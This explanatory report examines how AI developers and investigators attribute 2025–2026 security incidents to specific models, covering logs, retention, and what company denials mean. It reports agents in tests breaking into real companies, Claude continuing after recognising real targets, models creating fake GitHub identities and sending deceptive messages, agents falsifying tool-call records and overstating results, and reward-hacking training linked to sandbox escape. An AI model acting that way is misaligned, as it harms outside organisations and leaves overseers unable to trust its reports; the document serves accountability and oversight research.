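# How AI developers establish whether their model was involved in a security incident, and whether outsiders can check

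## What an AI-driven intrusion leaves behind, and who holds the records

In computer security, attribution means working out who or what was behind an attack. In some intrusions since 2025, an AI model has generated most of the commands, so investigators now want to know which model it was as well as who was running it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) mentions two such cases. In one, a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude Code against roughly thirty targets. In the other, a lone operator used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies.

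A model's developer, or lab, is the company that trained it. The operator is whoever was running the model when the incident happened. That may be a paying customer, a testing firm, a government body or a thief, and is sometimes the developer.

When a break-in looks like the work of an AI model, victims and reporters will ask the developers of the leading models whether theirs was involved. A developer may answer that its model was not involved, or that it found no evidence of involvement. The developer needs records to support either answer, and outsiders need records to check it. Several parties hold these records, and they mostly cannot read one another's.

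### How an agent works

A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a file or contact a website on its own. An agent is a model connected to software that acts on the model's output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software, which engineers call a harness or scaffolding, assembles a prompt from the user's instructions, a list of available tools and a few facts about the machine it is running on, then sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its input, such as a command to run or a page to look up. The software carries out the call, adds the result to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call, and one instruction from a user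 can set off hundreds of rounds.

The software may run on a laptop or a rented server, while the model usually runs on the developer's machines and customers reach it through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Each request to OpenAI's API carries an authorization header that identifies the account to bill. Codex also includes the conversation so far in every request. The developer's servers therefore receive a nearly complete account of the run, including the results of commands that ran on somebody else's computer. In very long runs, the software replaces the history with a condensed version, so the last request alone doesn't contain the full account. The stored record of a run, including its instructions, model output, tool calls and results, is called the transcript.

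Careful operators confine an agent's tool calls to a sandbox, an environment with limited access to files and the network. A sandbox restricts only what runs inside it. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers the command-line tool Codex supplies, while tools from other sources have to enforce their own limits.

### One request, from the model to the victim

When an operator runs an agent on a rented cloud machine and the agent contacts someone else's server, the request begins as text on the developer's machines. The model outputs a tool call containing a web address and perhaps some data to submit, and the API returns that text to the rented machine. A network connection to the victim's server opens only when the agent software on the rented machine runs the tool call, so the server records the rented machine's address. The agent software then pastes the server's reply into the next prompt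 and sends it to the developer. The developer's transcript therefore contains a fragment of the victim's data, perhaps an error message or a list of files.

In this arrangement, the attack traffic never crosses the developer's network. The developer has only the text of the command and the text of what came back, and must rely on the agent software's report of what happened in between. Chocron and colleagues include this limit in their definitions, under which the company hosting the model observes only what passes through its API, and the operator may rewrite outside content before the model receives it.

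Some tools run on the developer's side instead. OpenAI supplies some tools through its API, including web search, and its browsing agent Operator used OpenAI's browser rather than the user's. Sometimes the developer is also the operator, for instance while it tests an unreleased model. The connection then leaves from machines the developer controls, and the developer can keep an egress log, a record of the network traffic leaving a set of machines. This log does not depend on what the agent software reported, so it may still show the outgoing connection if a transcript has gone missing.

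An intruder can also work through a machine that belongs to an uninvolved third party. The victim then records that machine's address and learns nothing directly about the computer behind it. The agent that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, did this in July 2026. Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), relied partly on agent logs recovered from the third party's machine.

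### Who records what

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, written with partners in eight other countries, recommends that each log entry include an accurate timestamp, the source and destination addresses, a session number, web headers and, where appropriate, the user account and the command executed. For cloud systems, it also recommends recording logins and administrative changes. A victim that follows this advice can reconstruct much of an intrusion step by step. The guidance does not recommend a field for the name of an AI model, and it is hard to see how a victim would fill one in.

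Cloud and internet providers can connect an IP address to a customer. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016) describes how investigators usually find the provider that controls an address and subpoena the subscriber's name. This can fail because some providers keep the relevant logs only briefly, and some put many customers behind one shared address.

The operator has the instructions, the tools and the machine. Malicious operators will not volunteer these, but they can be careless with them. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study by the security group Cisco Talos, is based on prompt logs that applications such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini had left on the machines they ran on.

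The developer holds the most detailed records of the model's involvement. Chocron and colleagues assume that a hosting company logs the input, output, time, session identifier and account for every call. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers also store the model's reasoning text, the inputs and outputs of the surrounding software, and an identifier for the exact model. The operator may never have the full reasoning text. Codex, for example, receives a readable summary and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt.

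| Party | What it can record | What it normally lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Times, source addresses, headers, contents of requests, credentials used, commands run on its machines | The model, the prompts and the account behind them |
| Owner of a machine in the middle | Connections in and out, files and agent logs left behind | The identity of whoever is directing the agent |
| Cloud or internet provider | Which customer held which address and when; logins and administrative actions | The prompts, and the model that produced the traffic |
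| Operator | Instructions, tool calls and results, local prompt logs, an egress log if it keeps one | The model's full reasoning, where the developer encrypts it |
| Developer serving a customer | Account, session, time, input, output, reasoning text, model version | The network traffic, and anything the customer's software did not send back |
| Developer running its own model | Transcript, internal user or job, model version, egress log | Events inside the victim's systems that never reached the agent |

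Each party often holds fewer of these records than it could, partly because records are not kept indefinitely. The Australian guidance warns that a victim can take up to 18 months to discover an incident. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept API inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its policies. A victim who contacts a developer after a year may therefore find that it has deleted the decisive transcript. In other cases the developer never stored one, because OpenAI and Anthropic both offer approved customers zero data retention, an agreement not to store the customer's data by default.

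### What the victim is missing

As the table shows, the victim knows what happened to it but cannot name the model. The developer knows what its model produced across millions of sessions, but has no reason to pick out one of them until somebody tells it what to look for. Chocron and colleagues call this the observability gap, and point out that neither side can close it with only its own observations. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it had more than 17,000 recorded events from its intruder but still did not know which model had produced them. Five days later, OpenAI said that the models were its own, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

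One partial exception is that an agent's behaviour may reveal which model it runs on. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) studies whether a website can identify the model browsing it from clicks and keystrokes alone. A behavioural fingerprint of this kind supports a judgement about probability, which is weaker evidence than a log entry. Agents could also identify themselves. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes an internet standard under which automated programs sign their web requests, so that the receiving server can verify who sent them. This would help when an honest company's agent misbehaves, but an intruder can leave the signature off. The signature also identifies only the sender, who may be using any model.

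The agent software, even if investigators recover it, is also poor evidence of which model was used. Users can change the address to which Codex, OpenAI's agent, sends its prompts, as Bolin explains, and any service that supports the same protocol will work. Traces of Codex on a machine therefore do not show that it was using an OpenAI model.

### Attributing an attack to a model rather than a person

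Security researchers have been attributing attacks for decades. Some of their methods can also help investigate whether an AI model was involved, although the researchers weren't trying to establish that.

Lin illustrates the ordinary problem of attribution with an invented attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from the home computer of an 84-year-old woman in Arkansas, which a Chinese citizen has taken over from a computer in Greece. That person belongs to a Russian crime group whose head is friends with a Russian intelligence officer. Lin says the attack can be attributed to a machine, to the perpetrator who set the intrusion in motion, or to the party ultimately responsible, and that the right answer depends on what the person asking wants to do.

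An AI model used in an intrusion is closest to a tool, like the malicious software that investigators routinely collect and compare. Malicious software has to run on the victim's machine and often leaves a copy there to examine, but a model runs elsewhere and only its output reaches the victim, so the victim never gets a copy of the model.

The other evidence commonly used for attribution also becomes somewhat less useful. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* says that government investigators look at an attacker's techniques, malicious software and infrastructure, and combine these with what they know of its motives. Infrastructure and motive are good evidence about the operator who rented the server, but very weak evidence about which model the server was calling. Techniques may be better evidence of the model, because a model may well have characteristic ways of working,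 but these would appear in the activity of everyone who uses it. Investigators would ordinarily suspect the same group when two intrusions share an unusual habit. If the habit belongs to a model with millions of operators, the intrusions may be unrelated.

One operator can also use several models, so identifying the operator establishes little about which model was involved, unless the operator is the developer. The Mexican case involved products of two developers, and Cisco Talos observed one actor switch from a model that refused its requests to an uncensored one that complied. A developer that finds part of a campaign in its logs has therefore not shown that its logs cover all of it, and one developer's honest denial does not rule out the use of another developer's model.

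Lin notes that if an attack appears to come from an institution that monitors the traffic in and out of its networks, the institution may be able to show that it was not the source. An AI developer could make the same argument about the machines it runs itself, provided it monitors every route out of them. It could not do so for customers' agents, which connect to the world from the customers' own machines.

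### Models that anyone can download

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers save many versions during training, each called a checkpoint. Anyone with a checkpoint and enough hardware can run it, so a developer's policy on weights matters for what the developer can later know.

Some developers keep their weights private and sell access through an API. As long as nobody steals the weights and no other company hosts them, every run takes place on systems where the developer could have kept a record. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A customer may use one through a hosting company such as Fireworks AI, which may then have an account and a log, or run it on their own machines. Hugging Face analysed its own intrusion by running an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines, and noted that none of the attacker's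 data left its environment. An intruder can keep a run private in the same way. The model's developer then has no transcript of the run and no account to look up, so even a thorough search of its records could reveal nothing about the incident.

Chocron and colleagues consider only hosted models, because many of the most capable agents depend on them, including agents run by malicious operators. They propose that an authorised body, such as a police force, ask the hosting company to search a narrow window of its logs for a particular signal. They assume that the company searches faithfully and do not address the case where it colludes with the operator. That assumption is reasonable when the suspect is one of the company's many customers. It is much harder to accept when the suspect is the developer's own model, running on the developer's own machines, because the people searching the logs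 then work for a company that would prefer them to find nothing.

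## What it means to say a model was involved, and when a model is separate from the lab's own systems

Suppose a company searches its logs, finds nothing, and announces that its model was not involved. That sentence can mean at least four things, and a company can be right about one of them and wrong about another:

- The weights claim: no copy of our model's weights generated the attacker's commands.
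- The operator claim: neither our staff nor any test programme of ours was running the model.
- The infrastructure claim: the attack did not run on our machines or cross our network.
- The responsibility claim: whatever happened, somebody else should answer for it.

If the weights claim is true, the operator claim is also true, because nobody can have run a model that took no part. But the operator claim can be true when the weights claim is false. A suspected Chinese state group ran Claude Code in the campaign against roughly thirty targets, so Anthropic could truthfully say that its own staff had not run the model, but not that the model took no part. Even a true weights claim doesn't fully clear a lab, since one of its employees might have carried out the attack with a competitor's model.

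A model is fully separate from its developer's systems only when somebody else runs the weights on hardware that the developer doesn't control. If a customer's agent calls the model through the developer's API and breaks into a network, the attack traffic doesn't come from the developer's systems, but the model's computation still runs there. The developer's statement that "the attack did not come from our systems" can therefore mislead, because it is true only of the traffic.

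The meaning of a company's statement also depends on which of its models the statement covers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) connects three Claude models to break-ins at real organisations, and one of them was an internal research model rather than a product. A denial that names only a company's products would not cover a model like that.

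### How much of the attack the model carried out

People say a model was involved in an attack when it wrote code that a person later used, advised the person doing the hacking, or operated the attack itself, issuing the commands and reading the results.

Google's security researchers have found each kind. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers shifting towards industrial-scale use of AI. According to Gülen (2026), in *Google detects AI-assisted cyber exploit before mass attack*, the group had also found an attack program for a previously unknown software flaw. It believed somebody had developed the program with AI, but Google did not think they had used Gemini. Paganini (2026), in *Google*, reported that state-backed hackers had used Gemini for reconnaissance and support. An alleged China-linked group used Gemini to design a system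 that would carry out the early stages of an intrusion by itself. SiliconANGLE reports that the group never got past trying to build it, and that Google disabled the assets connected to the effort.

These cases leave different records. If a model operated the attack, an investigator can match the developer's transcript to the victim's logs. If the model only advised the attacker, the transcript may or may not name the target. If it wrote a program that somebody used months later, the transcript probably contains nothing about the victim. A developer who searched for the victim's name and addresses would then find no match, and could honestly report that even though its model had written the program used in the attack.

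A model's involvement can vary between victims of the same run. In one of Anthropic's three incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model operated the attack there itself, collecting the company's credentials and using them to get further into its systems. According to Anthropic, only code the model had written reached the other 14.

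### Whose systems were the Irregular tests?

Irregular is a security firm that builds test environments for AI developers. Its tests included capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden information. Irregular and its clients intended some of these environments to be closed, but a configuration error left them connected to the internet. In several tests, the fictional company shared its name with a real one. Between April and July 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached the internet from Irregular's environments and got into real organisations' systems.

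Anthropic's part is the best documented. The company wrote the prompt, which told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and Irregular supplied the environment. In the most serious incident, the model attacked the same real company in four runs, obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application before it concluded in its reasoning that the target was real and stopped.

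Anthropic says that all these evaluations ran on dedicated infrastructure that was separate from its sensitive internal systems and customer data, with no access to either. This version of the infrastructure claim is useful to Anthropic's customers, who would want to know whether the model could have reached their data. It has little bearing on the organisations that Claude broke into, because they were outside Anthropic's systems and the separation did nothing to protect them.

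The models' separation from the lab's most sensitive systems may even have made the incidents harder to notice, because the models were also separate from much of the lab's monitoring. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, Anthropic said that its internal security "was not a contributing factor", because the internet connection was open in somebody else's environment. The company also conceded that its security work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but mostly ran automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards.

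None of the victims raised the alarm, as far as the published accounts go. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and two days later Anthropic began a review of its own transcripts, which turned up the three incidents. The earliest dated from April. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published. It told Irregular on 27 July. On 29 July, according to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told OpenAI that one of its models had broken into a real website in the same way. These dates suggest that OpenAI learned of its incident because a competitor had gone through its own records. (Anthropic later found a fourth case, which Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reported in September.)

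The two companies also describe their positions differently. Anthropic refers to its own evaluations, prompt and transcripts, and describes Irregular as a partner. OpenAI says Irregular ran the tests, and relies on Irregular's investigation for what the model did to the website. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a firm can supply an environment to one client and run the whole test for another. But neither company could usefully make the operator claim, because a test that a lab commissions on its own unreleased model is the lab's test programme, whoever starts it. The parties themselves may not have been clear on the details. *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a person familiar with the matter told Axios the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

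Meta confirmed its own incident in early August. Its model had reached the internet and breached a third-party service during a test by Irregular. Meta blamed a testing misconfiguration.

A reporter then asked Irregular whether the companies already named were the only ones affected, and the firm declined to say, according to Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Its spokesperson said that the investigation was ongoing and that there were "no current open issues", but would not explain whether "issues" meant configuration errors or undisclosed break-ins. The statement also covers only current issues, so a flaw that Irregular had fixed in July would not count in August, however many companies it had affected.

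There was in fact another client.

### Google's "mistaken identity"

In May 2026, Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a test run by Irregular. It guessed passwords until it got into one, and used login details it found in public code repositories to get into the other two. Google confirmed this on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* approached it. Google had by then known for about seven weeks, since Irregular told Sabin that it had notified all the relevant labs in late July. Irregular therefore presumably knew about Google when it declined to answer the question in August. Google has not named the companies or said which Gemini model was involved, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026).

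Google did not dispute that Gemini got into three companies' sites during a test. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said that the model had used websites it took to be part of the test, had stopped in all three cases and had "acted appropriately". Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), drawing on reporting by The Verge, recounts that Google called this "mistaken identity" rather than misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) and gave that as its reason for not disclosing the incidents.

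*Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini took no information from any of the companies. That compares well with the Claude runs in which the model carried on after recognising a real system. *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Google said the incidents had caused no damage. Adkins said that Google had made sure the three companies knew about them.

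But Gemini had already got in before it stopped. "Mistaken identity" explains why the model entered the wrong companies' systems, but a company whose password it had guessed would still want to know. Google's reason for staying quiet also makes a lab's silence harder to interpret. If a lab publishes only the incidents it classes as misalignment, outsiders can't conclude from a lack of disclosures that there were no incidents, because the lab may have classed them as something else.

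### When a government body runs the model

On 25 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, began a cybersecurity evaluation that asked agents to break into three connected simulated networks. Unlike Irregular, AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It also switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking requests. The prompt listed the networks in scope and some systems that were out of scope, but did not cover what the agents were allowed to do on the open internet.

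Some of the models went well outside the simulation. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive messages to people who maintain software there. Martin reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 planted malicious code in a real project. AISI counted 19 events. OpenAI says that AISI attributed two of them to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest to another lab's models.

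Here the operator claim would be true for both labs, because AISI chose the task, wrote the prompt, opened the internet connection and ran the agents. The weights claim would be false for both. On the infrastructure claim, the traffic came from AISI's machines, but if AISI used the models through their developers' APIs, the developers' servers computed every step.

AISI was also much quicker to notice than anyone involved in the Irregular tests. Its security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days into the evaluation. It contained the activity within roughly an hour and told OpenAI on 3 August. An operator that watches its own network can catch what a developer reading transcripts months later might miss. AISI also knew which model it had assigned to each run, so OpenAI's account of its model's conduct rests on findings by a body with no commercial stake in the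 model.

GPT-5.6 Sol used an access credential that another lab's agent had left in public view, which would have made it hard for outsiders to tell whose model was involved. Someone at GitHub who looked only at the credential would have seen one user, although two developers' models had used it. An investigator who traced the credential to one lab and stopped there would have blamed that lab for both models' actions.

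### Copies beyond the developer's control

In all the cases so far, a developer had agreed to let the operator use the model. The four claims are more clearly distinct when the developer has not agreed, or no longer has any say in who uses the model.

If a thief copies a lab's weights and uses them in an attack, the lab's operator and infrastructure claims are true but its weights claim is false, and the lab has no transcript that would reveal this. A lab can therefore rely on its own logs only if it is confident that no copy has got out. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral, a security startup, used AI agents to find a way into Anthropic's sales, human resources and IT systems in that time. In October 2026, Anthropic confirmed limited access but said that the researchers had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations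 with Claude, as summarised in AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). This statement does not deny that Claude took part in anything, but a later denial based on Anthropic's logs would depend on statements of this kind being true.

A stranger can also use a model without having the weights. Unauthorised users reportedly got access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 through a vendor's environment, apparently without reaching Anthropic's core systems, according to VPNCentral's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment*. In a case like that, the developer may well have a transcript, which is good evidence of which model was used. But it is misleading about who used the model, because the account attached to it belongs to the vendor.

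The developer of an open-weight model can make the operator and infrastructure claims about almost any attack but can seldom support the weights claim.

Many people who download a model fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on their own data. This changes the weights, so if a fine-tuned copy were used in an incident, the developer could say its model was not involved, on the literal ground that the files don't match. Most people would find that evasive, because the copy started from the developer's weights and usually keeps much of what the developer trained into it. A candid denial would cover the developer's weights and anything derived from them.

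A model trained on another model's output may well write like the original, but it can do so without containing any of the original's weights. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) reported Google's announcement in February 2026 that "commercially motivated" actors had tried to copy Gemini by questioning it more than 100,000 times in one session and collecting the answers. If somebody used a model built this way in an attack, Google could correctly say that Gemini had not been involved, but outsiders who had noticed that the model wrote like Gemini might not believe Google.

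### What the wording commits a company to

In most of their statements about the incidents of 2026, labs admit that their model took the actions in question but deny something else. They seldom say outright that their model was not involved.

| Statement | Which of the four claims it makes |
|---|---|
| Google, May: it does not think attackers used Gemini to develop the attack program | The weights claim, as an opinion |
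| Anthropic, July: the tests ran on separate, dedicated infrastructure | The infrastructure claim, limited to sensitive systems and customer data |
| OpenAI, August: the test settings "did not reflect ordinary deployment" | None directly; it lends support to the responsibility claim |
| Anthropic, August: its internal security was not a contributing factor | The infrastructure claim, and a share of the responsibility claim |
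| Google, September: "mistaken identity", not misalignment | A partial responsibility claim, which concedes that the weights were Gemini's |
| Anthropic, October: nobody reached the model weights | None directly; it rules out one way a stranger could have obtained a copy |

A company that says "our model was not involved" is making a claim about the attack, and a single transcript can disprove it. To justify the claim, the company needs to have accounted for everywhere the model could have run, which is a lot of places if the model is widely used.

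"We do not believe our model was involved" is a statement of opinion that may rest on an exhaustive search or on a hunch about coding style. The wording is the same either way, so readers have to ask how confident the company is, and why, to judge how much weight to give it.

When a company says "We found no evidence that our model was involved," it is describing the result of its search. The statement can be true even if the model carried out the attack, and it is easiest to make for a company that has hardly looked. On 22 July 2026, Anthropic could have truthfully said that it had found no evidence of Claude breaking into a real company during a test, although Claude had been doing so since April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by 24 July.

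A company might say it "found no evidence" because it is careful not to claim more than it knows, or because it is careless or evasive and the phrase is safe. The phrase is informative only if the company also says which records it searched, over what period, and what it was looking for.

### Should the developer answer, or the operator?

The law is of little help so far. Martin says significant questions about legal liability are unanswered. Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond when asked whether victims were considering legal action or whether the police had been in touch.

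The operator chooses the target, tools, instructions and network connection, and is usually the only party that can watch the traffic and stop the model. The Irregular incidents seem to show how much this control matters. Four companies' models all broke into real organisations from the same firm's test environments, which gives reason to suspect the environments. The firm's spokesperson described the first three companies' cases as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". A guest on a BBC programme, quoted in Fortune (2026), similarly argued that the agents in the Anthropic case were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do".

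An operator's mistake became an intrusion partly because of how the model responded to it. Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in a test environment from Irregular, where its prompt said there was no internet access, and again at AISI, where internet access was deliberate. The weights were the same in both cases, although the operator, prompt and network were different. Models also responded differently to signs that a target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, but this did not make it stop, while the research model did stop. Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases, and in both sets of tests safeguards had been removed and the models had been asked to hack.

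Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments where it could score well by cheating. In simulated tests, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, more so than the same model before that training or several publicly available Claude models. Anthropic does not think cheating in training was the sole cause of the summer's incidents, but the result suggests that a developer's choices affect what happens later on somebody else's machines. In July, the company considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", but by the end of August it described them as a failure of operational security together with two alignment problems (motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task).

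Developers also can't easily take credit for a model's restraint while denying responsibility for its other actions. Adkins said the Gemini incidents showed the importance of training models to act responsibly. If training explains why Gemini stopped, it presumably also contributed to Gemini's attempts to guess a stranger's password.

Sometimes more than two parties are involved. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1673*, a coding agent reportedly took down a live website for 33 minutes. Google had trained the model, a third party had written a set of rules for the agent, and a programmer was running it on their own project. The database lists a system's developers separately from its deployers, which seems right.

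Being answerable can mean paying for the damage or giving an account of what happened. Who should pay depends on facts such as Irregular's misconfigured environment and AISI's vague prompt, but who should give an account is simpler to settle. If the weights run on servers the developer controls, the developer has records that nobody else can supply, so it owes an answer on the weights claim even if the operator was entirely to blame. Anthropic came close to accepting this in July, when it said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". The developer of an open-weight model can still account for how it trained the model and its decision to release it, but only the operator can say what a particular copy did.

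## The argument behind a denial, and the logs it depends on

When a developer searches its records and announces that its model was not involved, it relies on an argument that it rarely spells out. Suppose the model did take part in the incident. For the search to have brought this to light, five things have to be true:

1. **Coverage:** every place where the model could have run makes a record, so this run left one.
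2. **Retention and integrity:** the record still existed when the developer searched, and nobody had altered it.
3. **Linkage:** some trace that the victim holds matches an entry in the record.
4. **Sensitivity:** the search would have found that entry.
5. **Honesty:** the developer would have reported it.

The developer has reported no match, so the model did not take part.

The argument is valid, but each premise is usually only partly true, and a denial is no stronger than its weakest premise. Even a flawless search of 60% of the places where a model runs would miss any involvement in the other 40%. Small weaknesses also compound. If each of the five premises holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the developer would find real involvement about 59% of the time (0.9⁵) and tell the public it had found nothing the other 41%.

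The records a lab needs depend on what it claims. To show that it did not run the model in an incident, it needs records only of its own runs and the tests it commissioned, but to show that the model's weights were not used at all, it needs records of everyone else's runs too.

### Where a model can run

A developer can most easily check customer traffic on its own servers, but cloud companies also resell the leading models. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the records Anthropic requires for its most capable models stay with Amazon when a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, and with Google when the customer uses Google Cloud's Agent Platform. Anthropic handles the records itself when the customer uses Claude Platform on AWS, a different Amazon product. A search of Anthropic's own storage could therefore include one Amazon customer and miss another.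 To deny that Claude was involved in an attack, Anthropic would need Amazon and Google to search their records too.

A developer should know most about the runs it starts itself, but its records of these can also be incomplete. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined about 1,300 transcripts from the OpenAI test runs behind the Hugging Face intrusion. The agents in those runs had left messages for one another on an improvised message board, which gave METR a second record to compare with the transcripts. METR picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some of the rest was lost when the agents' environments reset. This is a good way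 to measure coverage, and any developer with an independent list of events could use it. But the estimate covers only runs that OpenAI already knew were relevant. OpenAI has said that agents had used such boards during training since May, so a search limited to formal tests would have missed some of the places where this behaviour occurred.

Outside testers have their own machines and records. Anthropic could review its tests with Irregular because it had the transcripts, but when a body like AISI runs the model, the developer may have to ask the tester which sessions belonged to which test.

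Relay services pass requests from many users to a developer through the services' own accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese AI labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. One relay network ran over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. These networks spread their traffic across Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms. Anthropic still has a record of whatever reaches its own API, so relays affect coverage less than linkage. The transcripts of one attack could be spread across hundreds of accounts at several companies.

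Relays also make it hard for anyone, even the attacker, to know which model was running. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, silently forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and showed its users Claude's replies. DeepSeek did much the same with some of its users. If a Moonshot customer had been running an attack, everything on the attacker's machine would have pointed to Kimi. Moonshot could have truthfully said that Kimi's weights were not involved, and Anthropic would have had no reason to search its logs, because nobody would have mentioned Claude.

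Conversely, people may believe they used a developer's model when they didn't. Anthropic found a criminal group that sold customers cheap access to "Claude" but gave them a different model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appear in 187 academic papers, and tested 24 of the models offered by three of them. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which checks whether a model's replies resemble those of the model the seller advertises. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a failed test doesn't prove which model produced the replies. But it does mean that an arrested hacker who tells the police "I used GPT-5" could be sincerely mistaken.

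### How long the records last

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required that prompts and outputs from its most capable models, which it calls Mythos-class and which include Claude Fable 5, be kept for 30 days. The rule applies on every platform that offers these models, and it initially covered business customers who had previously arranged for Anthropic to store nothing. The data is then deleted automatically unless an automated safety system has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

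Anthropic's July review of the Irregular tests could go back to April because the transcripts came from its own evaluations. If an ordinary customer's agent had broken into a company in April and nothing had flagged the session, under a 30-day limit the transcript would have been deleted by the end of May.

Under zero data retention, the developer does not keep prompts and responses for even 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes the developer's systems analysing them and then discarding them. A filter can still block a dangerous request as it arrives, and billing records presumably survive, which might show that an account was active at the time of an attack. But nobody can go back later and read what the model did, so a developer's statement that it "found no evidence" among these customers cannot be based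 on a review of transcripts.

Banks, law firms and hospitals have good reasons to want zero data retention, but so do attackers. Anthropic lists abuse of it among the ways that researchers tied to adversarial states got around its controls. The company's main objection is that a skilled attacker can divide an operation into many harmless-looking tasks across several accounts. A system that analyses each exchange and immediately deletes it cannot connect the tasks.

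In September 2026, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a compromise. A customer can keep its activity data in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of the traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or the use of stolen credentials. They send any alerts to the customer, whose own staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read the data. Customers can choose each feature separately. Anthropic planned to phase in the system during the autumn, and in the meantime it let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. Any later search will therefore miss those customers' sessions from that period.

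OpenAI has been testing a similar system, called Private Safety Processing, which sends the company a narrow warning signal without revealing the prompts or responses behind it (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). The data can stay on the customer's machines, or OpenAI can store it under encryption keys the customer controls.

Both designs help investigators more than zero retention does, because a transcript exists somewhere and a court may be able to order its owner to produce it. But the company that issues the denial doesn't hold the evidence. To search these records, Anthropic would have to ask its customers one by one. A bank whose credentials had been stolen would probably help, but a customer that had carried out the attack would control the evidence against itself.

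### Who can write to the log

Even a record that survives may be wrong, so an investigator needs to know who could have written to it. A transcript can be false even if nobody has tampered with it, because it contains the model's own account of its progress as well as the results that the agent software reports. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work. A model's claim of a successful break-in is a reason to call the supposed victim, but it doesn't prove that the break-in happened.

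Agents can also corrupt the record on purpose. In the Hugging Face case, METR found falsified tool-call records in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined. It found no agent that had succeeded in editing a past transcript, but it could not rule out that one had.

The developer's own staff may also be able to change or delete entries. Anthropic says it records each time a reviewer opens a retained customer conversation, in a tamper-proof log that the reviewer cannot suppress or modify. This helps protect customers' privacy, but it only records who read a transcript. To check whether the transcripts are complete, an outsider would need some protection on the transcripts themselves, such as a tamper-evident log or attestation (a signed statement by hardware or software about what was run on it).

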